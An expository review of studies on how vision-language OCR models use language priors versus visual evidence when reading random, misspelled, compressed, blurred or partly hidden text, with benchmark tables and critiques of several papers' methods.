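A misspelling test leaves most of the page as ordinary text, so a model can still use the words around each altered one. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) removed this help in stages, ending with pages of random letters. It mainly studied DeepSeek-OCR, an OCR-specialised VLM built to store long texts compactly as images. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) reported that the model recovers about 97% of a text when there are fewer than ten text tokens for each visual token, and about 60% when there are twenty. If the model guessed some of those words from its knowledge of language, the visual tokens hold less of the text than these figures suggest.

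### From ordinary pages to random ones

DeepSeek-OCR can process the same page at several sizes. Tiny mode uses a 512×512-pixel image and 64 visual tokens, Small uses 640×640 pixels and 100 tokens, and Base uses 1024×1024 pixels and 256 tokens. Each visual token covers 64×64 pixels in every mode, but the smaller modes shrink the page more, so each token covers more text. On a page of 1,000 text tokens, each visual token covers about 16 text tokens in Tiny, 10 in Small and 4 in Base. Tiny and Small squeeze the page into a square, while Base keeps its proportions by adding blank margins. Changing the mode can therefore change the number of visual tokens, the size of the letters and their proportions at once.

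Liang and colleagues took the text of 112 English pages from a public benchmark called Fox, with 600 to 2,500 text tokens per page, and rendered it as plain images. They then made four kinds of altered page:

- Absurd words replace key nouns, verbs and phrases, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly".
- Swaps exchange two letters within 5% or 10% of the words.
- Shuffles put all the letters of 5% or 10% of the words in a new order.
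- Random pages consist entirely of strings of two to ten random letters, with capitals and small letters mixed.

The table gives average precision in percent. Liang and colleagues don't define precision, but it is probably the share of words in the output that match the reference.

| Page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Absurd words | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
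| Swaps in 10% of words | 78.1 | 88.1 | 93.8 |
| Shuffles in 10% of words | 76.7 | 86.6 | 94.0 |
| Random letters | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

Absurd words lowered the score by 11.2 points in Tiny, 3.7 in Small and 0.6 in Base, so with enough visual tokens the model hardly relied on the sentence making sense. Random letters, however, lowered the score by 36 points even in Base.

The averages are safer to use than the results broken down by page length. For shuffled words, the breakdowns are identical at 5% and 10% even though the averages differ, and they fit the 10% averages better. There are also few long pages, with only about 12 of the 112 having more than 1,300 text tokens.

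In its transcripts, DeepSeek-OCR read "ayreadl", which is "already" with two letters swapped, as "already". It read "eepetadr", a shuffle of "repeated", as "expected", a real word with a similar outline. In an absurd sentence, it changed "Squeaker" to "Square" and both "breadboxed" and "rebound" to "rebroadcast", yet it copied "whispers" correctly, though that word made no more sense there. On a random page, "EYuoV qUtjpy pWxZCks" became "E'vuol u'qtippy piwZckus", which keeps most of the printed letters but adds vowels and apostrophes that make the strings easier to pronounce. The model evidently used the letters, but it also seems to have altered them to fit familiar letter patterns.

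DeepSeek-OCR's results in Base mode suggest that familiar letter patterns within a word help it much more than sentence meaning does. The absurd pages don't test the effect of meaning alone, though, because they also contain "breadboxed" and "breadflutter", which are missing from most dictionaries.

### Real words in the wrong order

In *ZeroSense*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of sentence context on DeepSeek-OCR. They made five random versions of each of 1,478 document images by swapping lines of similar size and shuffling the words within each line. This changed the words around each word without changing its appearance. They compared precision at different compression ratios (text tokens per visual token).

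| Compression | Original order | Shuffled order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.0 |
| 5× | 97.0% | 96.2% | 0.8 |
| 7.5× | 95.6% | 92.5% | 3.1 |
| 10× | 92.8% | 86.3% | 6.5 |
| 12.5× | 88.0% | 77.6% | 10.4 |
| 15× | 80.8% | 66.1% | 14.7 |
| 17.5× | 70.5% | 51.9% | 18.6 |

This is the best evidence that a small visual-token budget makes a model rely more on context. At 2.5× compression, word order made no difference, and the loss grew steadily as compression increased. The result matches the weighing rule from the first section, that the prior matters more as the image evidence gets weaker. It doesn't show whether the evidence weakens because there are fewer tokens or because the letters are smaller, since both change with compression.

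At higher compression, the output can be fluent but unrelated to the page, so a fluent transcript doesn't show that the model could read the text. Liang and colleagues rendered long stories as single images. In Base mode, DeepSeek-OCR transcribed the first 2,500 text tokens of one story almost perfectly, though it changed the name of a road from "Xingfu" to "Yingxiu". At 3,000 tokens, it opened with a grammatical sentence about the growth of the internet, which has nothing to do with the story. It repeated phrases when given slightly longer versions, and by 8,500 tokens it produced no usable text.

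### Other systems on the same random pages

Liang and colleagues also tested systems from other developers. Most are end-to-end systems, in which one model turns the page image directly into text, whereas a pipeline first locates the text and then passes each piece to a recogniser.

| System | Ordinary text | Random letters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% | 4.9 |
| MonkeyOCR 3B | 97.4% | 80.0% | 17.4 |
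| MonkeyOCR 1.2B | 96.6% | 71.6% | 25.1 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base | 97.9% | 61.7% | 36.2 |
| SmolDocling | 94.3% | 56.8% | 37.5 |
| GOT-OCR | 98.0% | 57.7% | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98.7% | 56.8% | 41.9 |
| dots.ocr | 97.4% | 46.3% | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 98.1% | 46.9% | 51.2 |
| Nougat | 96.8% | 37.9% | 58.9 |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8% | 38.0% | 59.8 |

The table leaves out MinerU, a pipeline that scored only 8.9% on ordinary text because it mistook the whole page for a single box.

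Liang and colleagues conclude that end-to-end systems depend heavily on linguistic priors and that traditional pipelines are much more robust. PaddleOCR-v5's results support the claim about pipelines, but it is the only working pipeline in their comparison. The claim about end-to-end systems is too sweeping, because MonkeyOCR 3B still got 80% of random pages right. Liang and colleagues class MonkeyOCR as end-to-end, whereas Wei and colleagues list its 1.2B version among the pipelines. It is hard to classify because it locates blocks of text before a VLM reads them. Cropping the page may make the letters easier to read, but a language model still writes the output, so having one doesn't make a system fail on random letters.

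The visual-token budget explains much of the difference between DeepSeek-OCR's own modes, but it poorly predicts which of two different models will do better. Wei and colleagues list averages for a different benchmark of 3,949 visual tokens per page for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and dots.ocr, but only 256 for GOT-OCR. GOT-OCR still beat both on random pages by more than ten points.

### Why a model can fail on random text

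When a model reads ordinary pages well and random pages badly, something about ordinary text must be helping it, though not necessarily context. Random pages differ from ordinary ones in several ways, and some of these differences would cause errors even in a model that never guesses a word from its surroundings.

#### Too little visual detail

The model may be unable to tell the letters apart because they are too small or because too many share a visual token. The prior can make up for this on ordinary text but not on random text. DeepSeek-OCR's Tiny mode fits this explanation well. Its precision on random pages fell from 26.8% on the shortest pages to 2.9% on those with 1,700 to 1,800 text tokens. GOT-OCR, which also has a fixed visual token budget, fell from 70.1% on the shortest pages to 10.7% on the longest.

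Other results suggest that crowding isn't the main problem for these models. If it were, the shortest pages of random letters should have been much easier to read. In Base mode, the shortest pages have only about 2.5 text tokens per visual token. DeepSeek-OCR read 99.6% of the text on pages of this length correctly even with absurd words, but only 63.5% with random letters. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which uses more visual tokens for larger images, scored 58.6% on the shortest random pages and 56.2% on those with 1,700 to 1,800 text tokens.

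Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?*, tried to separate the effect of small letters from that of too few visual tokens. They pasted short texts (under 5,000 characters) and long texts (over 15,000) onto canvases of the same size, so that DeepSeek-OCR received letters of equal size. It read the short texts much better, and Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the long texts exceed the capacity of the visual tokens. However, a token that lies over text covers about the same number of letters in both cases, and the short texts leave more of the canvas blank. The result shows that the total amount of text matters, but this could also be because the model loses its place when writing a long transcript.

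In their second experiment, Zhuang and colleagues took pages with high error rates, shifted the text by a few pixels at a time and kept the best transcript. For nearly all pages of medium length, some shift brought the error close to zero, while the longest pages stayed unreadable. The shift changes where the patch grid cuts the letters, so the model can fail on a page it could read if the text were in a slightly different position. The pages contained long passages of ordinary prose, and only the order of the passages was randomised, so the model could still use its language prior to help recover the letters.

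The image-reconstruction training that helped *MonkeyOCRv2* on CHAOS-Bench also nearly halved the accuracy gap between coherent and scrambled text at low resolution. Some of the apparent dependence on language therefore comes from a lack of visual detail.

#### Unfamiliar output

A string such as "pWxZCks" may need four or five text tokens, and each extra token adds another chance of error. If a model got each token right 90% of the time, it would write 59% of five-token strings correctly (0.9⁵). Such strings are also rare in ordinary documents, so models are trained on few of them. The training data for *MonkeyOCRv2* therefore include random combinations of characters, to cover rare characters and symbols.

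*Byte Language Models* (2026) offers indirect support. It compares models that write subwords with models that write bytes, which are smaller units, typically one per English letter. The byte models did consistently better on two benchmarks of reading text in images. But those benchmarks contain mostly meaningful text, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss on random letters comes from subwords.

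To check whether a model has trouble writing odd strings, researchers can give it the same strings as typed text and ask it to repeat them. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), the recent model Qwen3.6-plus copied words that contain a digit, an @ sign or the start of a web address with 100% accuracy from text and 98.5% from page images. This model could write odd strings, and having to read them from an image lowered its accuracy only slightly. Copying typed text is easier than reading an image because the input already contains the pieces the model has to write, so a perfect score doesn't rule out all difficulty with assembling them. But a model that failed even at copying would have a problem unrelated to vision. Liang and colleagues report no such check for the systems they compared.

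#### Mixed capitals and small letters

Several letters, including c, o, s, u, v, w, x and z, have nearly the same shape in upper and lower case. A reader has to tell the two apart by size, or by knowing that capitals rarely occur inside a word. A random string of six letters has about an 89% chance of containing at least one of these eight. DeepSeek-OCR read "pWxZCks" as "piwZckus", with small letters in place of the capital W and C.

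PaddleOCR-v5 read 89.5% of the random text, so the images contain enough information to distinguish most capitals from small letters of the same shape. A model that shrinks the page may lose the small differences in size between them, and a model that relies on normal capitalisation will get the case wrong even when it sees the shapes clearly. Repeating the test with only small letters would show how much mixed case contributes to the errors.

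#### Runaway transcripts

A few very bad pages can also make an average much worse. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026), a study of the script used for Hindi, found that DeepSeek-OCR had the lowest median character error rate of all the systems, at 1.2% to 1.5%, but a far worse mean. In 2% to 3% of samples it fell into endless repetition, producing transcripts up to 71.6 times as long as the correct text. Something similar may explain an odd result in Tiny mode, where pages with absurd words scored 1.9% at 1,400 to 1,500 text tokens but 46.8% at 1,500 to 1,600. Reporting medians, or counting the endlessly repeating transcripts separately, would make the comparison between ordinary and random pages more reliable.

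#### Evidence for the prior itself

The language prior remains part of the explanation despite these alternatives. A model that reads "ayreadl" as "already" has produced the only common word with those letters, a result that none of the four problems above explains as well. *LinguDistill* (2026) comes closer to testing the prior directly. It describes a way to restore the language ability a model loses when it learns to process images. On a standard OCR benchmark, the resulting model correctly read seven fewer isolated random strings, such as "PEAEC", than a baseline did. Its score on regular printed text fell by only one, and its score on artistic lettering rose by one. A stronger prior should have this effect, but the same training also lowered scores on several document tasks, so it may have weakened the model's vision as well.

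### A few random words and a whole page of them

On FaithC4, random strings added less than a point to the word error rate of most VLMs. On the random pages of Liang and colleagues, most models lost between 35 and 60 points. Much of this difference arises because an English FaithC4 page contains so few random words that misreading all of them would add only 4.1 points.

Dividing the increase by its maximum, the share of altered words, makes the two kinds of test easier to compare. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the result was about a third. The single-word test by Lee and colleagues gives a similar figure: the model returned 76.2% of random words exactly as printed, so it misread about a quarter. A model that misreads a quarter to a third of random strings would score roughly 70% on a page made of them. The older Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 46.9%, so this calculation accounts for much of the gap but perhaps not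 all of it. Mixed case and differences between the models could explain the rest.

DeepSeek-OCR's results allow a comparison between shuffled words in ordinary text and words on random pages. In Base mode, shuffling the letters in 10% of the words lowered precision by 3.9 points. If precision counts whole words and the other words were unaffected, the model got about 39% of the shuffled words wrong. On random pages it got 38% of the words wrong. In Small mode, the same calculation gives error rates of 87% for isolated shuffled words and 58% for random pages. These estimates are rough, and a shuffled word is more likely than a random one to suggest a real word. Still, they don't suggest that an odd string is easier to read when ordinary text surrounds it.

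A small effect on a page's average score can matter a great deal to someone who needs unusual strings, such as product codes. Across 12 systems, Lee and colleagues found that those with a larger loss from random words on FaithC4 tended to be worse at finding product codes in real documents, a strong correlation (−0.76). Qwen3-VL-4B was the clearest exception, with a moderate loss on FaithC4 but the worst score on the codes.

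### Splitting the score into three parts

Gao and colleagues tried to measure how much of DeepSeek-OCR's score comes from the image and how much from context. They assume that

score = contextual inference + (raw recognition × text preserved).

Contextual inference is what the model gains by guessing from context. Raw recognition is the model's basic ability to read text in an image, and text preserved is the share of the text that remains after compression into visual tokens.

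To estimate these quantities, Gao and colleagues built a second set of pages with the same layout and type size as the originals but almost unpredictable text. At each step, a language model (Qwen2.5-7B) calculated the probability of every next token, and a program picked one at random from those below a very low threshold. These tokens typically had a probability between one in a million and one in ten million. Unlike the random pages of Liang and colleagues, these pages contain existing vocabulary tokens, so each token still has familiar letter patterns.

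The calculation then has three steps:

1. Subtract the score on the unpredictable pages from the score on the original pages. The difference is contextual inference.
2. Estimate raw recognition from pages on which human annotators confirmed that the rendering preserved all the text, assuming that it falls in a straight line as compression increases.
3. Divide the score on the unpredictable pages by raw recognition. The result is the share of text preserved.

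For the Fox pages, Gao and colleagues report these figures, in percent:

| Compression | Original pages | Unpredictable pages | Contextual inference | Raw recognition | Text preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5× | 95.5 | 71.7 | 23.8 | 76.1 | 93.9 |
| 10× | 93.4 | 51.9 | 41.5 | 68.6 | 77.2 |
| 12.5× | 90.6 | 36.6 | 54.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| 15× | 83.0 | 19.5 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 38.9 |
| 17.5× | 81.3 | 13.3 | 67.0 | 46.0 | 27.4 |

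The first two columns of scores are direct measurements, and the gap between them grows. At 17.5×, DeepSeek-OCR gets 81.3% on ordinary pages but only 13.3% on unpredictable ones. A user who saw only the 81.3% would greatly overestimate how much of the text the visual tokens hold.

The other three columns depend on assumptions. Contextual inference is the difference between two scores, so it includes anything that makes the unpredictable pages harder, such as tokens the model rarely writes. Gao and colleagues' word-order test suggests that sentence context explains only part of that difference, because shuffling real words at 17.5× lowered the score by 18.6 points rather than 67. The two tests used different documents, so the comparison is approximate.

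Raw recognition is the weakest part of the calculation. Gao and colleagues define it as separate from the damage done by compression, yet their estimate of it falls from 76.1% to 46.0% as compression increases. If the estimate stayed at 76.1%, the share of text preserved at 17.5× would be about 17%, not 27.4%. On a second set of documents, OmniDocBench, the model scored 40.4% on unpredictable pages at 7.5×. That should be impossible, because its estimated raw recognition was 39.5%, which should be the most it could achieve without help from context.

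## Reading blurred, small and partly hidden text

A clearly printed misspelling gives a model all the evidence it needs, so if the model writes the usual spelling anyway, it has overridden that evidence. Blur, stains, glare and low resolution remove evidence instead. When a coffee stain hides some letters, a reader has to guess them or leave them out.

Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between their own misspellings, which change characters but keep them legible, and tests that obscure characters without changing them. Under the weighing rule from the first section, a fully covered letter gives no evidence for one reading over another, so the reading depends only on the prior. An ideal reader would also complete the word from context, so a model that does this hasn't been shown to ignore visible letters. With damaged text, it is more useful to ask whether the output distinguishes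 the letters the model read from those it guessed.

### A smudged word and a smudged digit

Suppose invoice number 20817 includes the sentence "Please pay the full amount within 30 days". One smudge covers the "oun" in "amount" and another covers the 8. "Amulet" would also fit the first gap, but it makes no sense there, so "amount" is almost certainly right. Context doesn't help with the digit. If the digit is completely hidden, a guess has a one in ten chance of being right. If the smudge leaves a curve that could belong to a 3 or an 8, the chance is about one in two.

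Both guesses produce clean text. An accountant who receives "20317" has no reason to doubt it, and no spelling checker will flag it. People will notice the error only if they compare the number with the page, the seller's records or another copy of it.

A model can respond to the damage in three ways. It can transcribe what is visible and leave a gap, as in "20_17". It can fill the gap and mark what it inferred, as in "am[oun]t", a convention that editors of damaged manuscripts use. Or it can abstain and leave the passage to a person. *From Plausibility to Verifiability* (Gong, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) treats OCR as a choice between accepting a transcript and abstaining.

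The best response depends on how harmful an error is compared with a gap. Suppose a gap does 1 unit of harm, an unnoticed wrong guess does k units, and the guess has probability p of being right. An unmarked guess then does (1 − p) × k units of harm on average, so it is better than a gap only if p is greater than 1 − 1/k. The table assumes that p is 99.9% for "amount" and at most 50% for the digit. The harm values are invented.

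| Use of the transcript | Cost of a wrong guess (k) | Guess if p is above | "amount" | The digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search index of old newspapers | 1 | 0% | Guess | Guess |
| Paying invoices | 20 | 95% | Guess | Leave a gap |
| Scholarly edition | 10,000 | 99.99% | Leave a gap or mark the guess | Leave a gap or mark the guess |

Marking a guess makes a mistake less harmful, because the reader knows where to check. But a transcript full of marks is slow to use.

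*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) uses a similar contrast to test models on scientific figures in which a chosen piece of text is heavily blurred. In one condition, the model can infer the answer from the rest of the figure. For example, the colour of a line may identify a blurred legend label, or the plotted values may imply the units on an axis. In the other condition, the figure has no such clues, and the model should respond that it can't tell. The blurred text looks much the same in both conditions, so a model can't pass both by always guessing or always declining to answer.

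### Where context rescues unreadable text

Many older programs for reading signs and labels cut out each word and tried to read it from the crop alone. *CLIPTER* (Aberdam, Bensaïd and colleagues, 2023) gave such programs information about the whole scene, using an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. A recogniser called PARSeq had misread three poor-quality crops as "part", "s" and "beef", but with the scene added it read them correctly as "exit", "5" and "beer".

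Across 12 benchmarks with about 220,000 words, the scene raised PARSeq's average accuracy from 87.8% to 88.3%. The gain is small, probably because most of the words are legible without help. The scene also seems to provide some of the same information as a language model. ABINet, a recogniser with a built-in language model, gained 0.4 points from the scene, while a version without the language model gained 1.8.

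A VLM receives the whole image from the start. *VCR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well these models use it. In the test, first released in 2024, a Wikipedia picture appears above its caption, and a white bar covers some five-word phrases in the caption, leaving only the top and bottom edges of the letters. In the hard version, just one or two pixels of most letters remain visible. The prompt tells the model to guess the covered text, so inference is the correct response. The test excludes phrases that contain numbers, names, places or dates, so the covered text is more like "amount" than like an invoice number.

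The table gives the percentage of English phrases that each model restored exactly, with the picture and with the caption alone.

| Model | Easy, with picture | Easy, caption only | Hard, with picture | Hard, caption only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.7 | 83.0 | 28.1 | 38.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 72.8 | 41.7 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | 91.6 | 94.6 | 73.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.7 | 93.4 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
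| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.8 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 91.9 | 87.7 | 79.8 | 67.3 |

Seven volunteers tried a sample of the puzzles and restored 96.7% of the easy phrases and 91.1% of the hard ones. By early 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was close to human accuracy on the easy phrases.

The models could not have restored these phrases from the language prior alone. GPT-4o writes fluent Chinese, yet in the Chinese version it restored 14.9% of the easy phrases and 2.2% of the hard ones, while people restored 98.6% and 91.8%. The models must rely heavily on the visible slivers of ink and use context to help choose among the words that fit them.

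Adding the picture lowered the scores of most of the older models, although the total image size stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cutting the image into pieces may lose the position of important details. The Qwen2.5-VL models scored higher with the picture. On a private set of 100 English examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did better with the picture, restoring 74.0% of the phrases compared with 58.5% without it.

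The models of 2026 also rely heavily on the scene, as the SceneFaith results showed, but they do so even when the letters are legible. A dolphin in the picture would help a model read a blurred sign, but it also makes the model more likely to read a clear sign that says "dolphiin" as "dolphin".

### Marking what is missing

In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can leave out text they can't see. Their benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 questions about damaged receipts, identity cards and other documents. A question might ask for the ID number on a partly covered card.

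The benchmark sorts the characters of each answer by visibility. The model should copy clear characters. It should include damaged but recognisable characters and report them as unclear. It should leave a space in place of characters that nobody could recognise. In an example from He and colleagues, damage partly covers the "e" in "Beautiful" and completely hides the "ti". The correct output keeps the "e" and leaves a gap before "ful". The benchmark counts it as an error if the model fills in the missing letters, although most readers would readily do so.

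The scores below are edit-distance similarities, in percent, averaged over the whole benchmark.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.6 | 32.8 | 17.0 | 22.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 6.1 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
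| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained for this task | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

He et al. attribute the low scores to models failing to detect the damage and relying on language priors instead. This explanation seems incomplete, given the scores on clear characters.

GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters than on unclear ones, and InternVL3-78B scored only 6.1% on the clear ones, even though language priors should interfere little with reading letters that anyone can make out. On undamaged images from OCRBench, a general reading benchmark, GPT-4o correctly answered 163 of 200 questions of this kind.

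The answer format is a more likely cause. Models have to report the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer separately, and one that reads well can still fail to do this. Training on the task teaches the format as well as caution, so the jump to 58.1% reflects both. The labels are also imperfect, because the team checked which damaged characters were still visible by showing each one on its own to several VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is also one of the models tested.

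Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, use a different convention in their benchmark, Blur-OCR. The model transcribes everything, including its guesses, and tags the parts it rates as unreliable. A tag counts as correct if the text inside it is wrong. A correct guess of "Beautiful" therefore needs no tag, however bad the smudge, but would be marked down under KIE-HVQA. Neither convention is right for every task, so the user has to tell the model which one to follow.

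According to Papernotes' summary of *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, the 2,048 test images show text from Project Gutenberg books with artificial noise, blur, low resolution, background textures and covered patches. The main score, F1, has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of tagged words that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong words that are tagged).

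| System | F1 for tagging errors | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, errors flagged by entropy | 0.410 | 84.0% |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.491 | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.685 | 83.9% |

The three commercial models got roughly a sixth to a quarter of the words wrong and rarely marked those words as doubtful. Guan and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards only accuracy, because it sometimes rewards a guess but never an admission of doubt.

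Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Using entropy to flag errors scored twice as high as using the best commercial model's own tags. The probabilities therefore contain information about likely errors that an ordinary transcript leaves out.

The trained model's recall was 0.620, which together with its F1 implies a precision of about 0.77. In 100 words of damaged text, it would make about 16 errors and tag 10 of them, along with 3 correct words. The other 6 errors would be untagged and look like reliable text. The model was trained on images with the same kinds of artificial damage as the test images, so it might do worse on real documents.

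The commercial models in both benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* reports that newer and larger VLMs cope better with ambiguous images than earlier ones, but still tend to follow instructions so strictly that they make up an answer. That study tested image classification rather than transcription, but the same tendency would be a problem for OCR, where the usual prompt asks for all the text and doesn't mention unreadable parts.

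### How much damage models tolerate

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, used their benchmark OCR-Robust to compare 18 systems on damaged images. Its 812 questions require some reasoning as well as reading. Of these, 482 concern documents, receipts, signs, handwriting and similar material, and 330 concern charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Each image is shown undamaged and with five kinds of damage, each at three strengths: glass blur (as if seen through textured glass), motion blur, elastic distortion, shifted colour channels and snow.

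The team chose these five after trying 18 kinds of damage on six models. They adjusted the strength of each kind so that all of them changed the image's appearance by a similar amount, according to a standard measure of visual similarity. Even so, pixelation cut the models' accuracy by 46% on average and glass blur by 45%, while fog and low contrast cut it by only 4% each and frost by 2%. Accuracy evidently depends on whether the damage breaks up the strokes of the letters, and a page can look much worse to a person without becoming much harder for a model to read.

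The next table covers the 482 questions on documents and similar material. "Retained" is accuracy on damaged images divided by accuracy on undamaged ones.

| System | Undamaged accuracy | Retained on average | Retained in the worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 98.6% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 79.7% | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 91.1% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.6% | 98.6% | 88.2% |
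| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 54.2% | 90.3% | 77.0% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then GPT-5.1 | 52.9% | 90.2% | 75.3% |

Most systems kept over 90% of their accuracy on average. The worst-condition figures make the damage look a little greater than it is, because the lowest of 15 scores will be low partly by chance.

GPT-5.1 retained more when it was given the image than when it worked from another model's transcript. A transcript gives only one reading of each doubtful letter, and the second model can't check the image. Transcribing first had helped on clearly printed product codes, so the better method may depend on the state of the page. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 was the only OCR system in this comparison, and a better one might eliminate the difference.

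On documents, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which reasons before answering, kept 96.1% of its accuracy, while the ordinary version kept 90.3%. The Thinking version had also rewritten more on misspelled signs. Both results would make sense if reasoning leads a model to rely more on context, which helps when letters are missing and hurts when they are legible but unusual. But on charts and tables, the Thinking version kept less of its accuracy than the ordinary version, 89.2% against 92.1%.

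Damage to the image generally reduced accuracy more on charts, tables and diagrams. In their worst condition, the systems kept 67.6% of their accuracy on average, compared with 82.6% on documents. Shifted colours were one of the main causes, and several models lost over 40% of their accuracy at the highest strength. Different types of damage can also compound each other. Pixelation and snow together lowered GPT-5.1's score by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects.

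OCR-Robust provides little evidence about whether models guess. Every question has an answer, models are told to give only that answer, and a correct guess scores the same as a correct reading. Cheng and colleagues also excluded pixelation from the main test because it made letters unrecognisable, which is when a model should abstain.

A test that scores the transcript itself gives a similar picture of mild damage, with one dramatic exception. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* used 100 Hindi sentences in 40-pixel type and made three damaged copies of each image. One has a slight blur, one has noise on 6% of its pixels, and one went down to 45% of its size and back up again. Six systems read all the versions, with these character error rates in percent:

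| System | Clean | Blur | Noise | Low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR (traditional) | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| olmOCR-7B | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited-OCR | 3.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 3.6 | 111.8 | 3.4 | 51.9 |

The first four systems' results barely changed. The traditional program was as steady as the VLMs, so these results give no evidence that a language model helps or harms reading at this level of damage.

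DeepSeek-OCR's two very high figures come from the few endlessly repeating transcripts described in the previous section. Its error rate could exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors. On blurred images, the longest transcript accounts for nearly all of the average error per sentence, and the blur hardly affected a typical sentence. Unlimited-OCR, a related model with a built-in guard against repetition, never produced a transcript longer than 3.8 times the correct length on these images, but its transcripts of real scans averaged four times the correct length.

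A program can catch most runaway transcripts by comparing their length with the amount of text that would fit on the page, but this check would miss the wrong digit in the invoice number.

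## Unusual letter shapes, tested on models and people

Researchers can leave letters sharp, rather than blurring or covering them, but arrange them in ways that models have rarely seen, for example by cutting characters up or printing two words on top of each other. People can often still read these images, so researchers can use them to compare people and models directly.

### Cut characters and overlaid words

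In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made two sets of images. For the Chinese set, they took 100 four-character idioms, cut the characters in half horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined halves of different characters into new shapes. For the English set, they took 100 eight-letter words, printed the first four letters in red and the last four in green, and laid one half over the other. For example, "hardware" becomes a red "hard" and a green "ware" in the same place.

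Ten native speakers took part, with a reported accuracy of 100%. The table shows the percentage of idioms that each of nine models got exactly right. The basic prompt asked only for the text, the detailed prompt explained that each shape combines parts of two characters, and the contextual prompt added that the text is an idiom. The last column gives each model's highest average similarity under any prompt, which includes credit for partly correct answers.

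| Model | Basic | Detailed | Contextual | Best similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.3 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| LLaVA (two 7B models) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

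On the English words, GPT-5 did best, with 20% correct under a detailed prompt. Most of the open models scored close to zero.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that people use structural knowledge that the models lack. Readers expect characters to consist of parts that combine according to rules, which helps them rebuild cut-up characters. On this view, making models larger may not be enough, and they may need a design that explicitly represents the parts of characters.

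These results deserve little weight. The preprint server arXiv withdrew the paper in December 2025. It had been a spotlight paper at the Agents4Science 2025 conference, where AI systems are both the primary authors and the reviewers, according to A*STAR's *Spotlight Paper at Agents4Science 2025*. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* found code for making the images but none for querying the models or scoring their answers. The paper also reports no scores for the same words printed normally and doesn't describe the instructions given to the human readers.

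Even at face value, the human scores can reflect the use of context as well as knowledge of character structure. A four-character idiom is a fixed phrase, so someone who recognises two of the characters can often supply the others. The participants may have done well partly because they used context better than the models did.

### Other explanations for the gap

Later studies used different stimuli but tested some of the alternatives more carefully, including image resolution. Resolution clearly matters for small print. In *Know When to Zoom* (2026), enlarging printed codes raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy from 38.6% to 70.2% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 72.4% to 83.5%. For some unusual letters, however, a smaller image works better.

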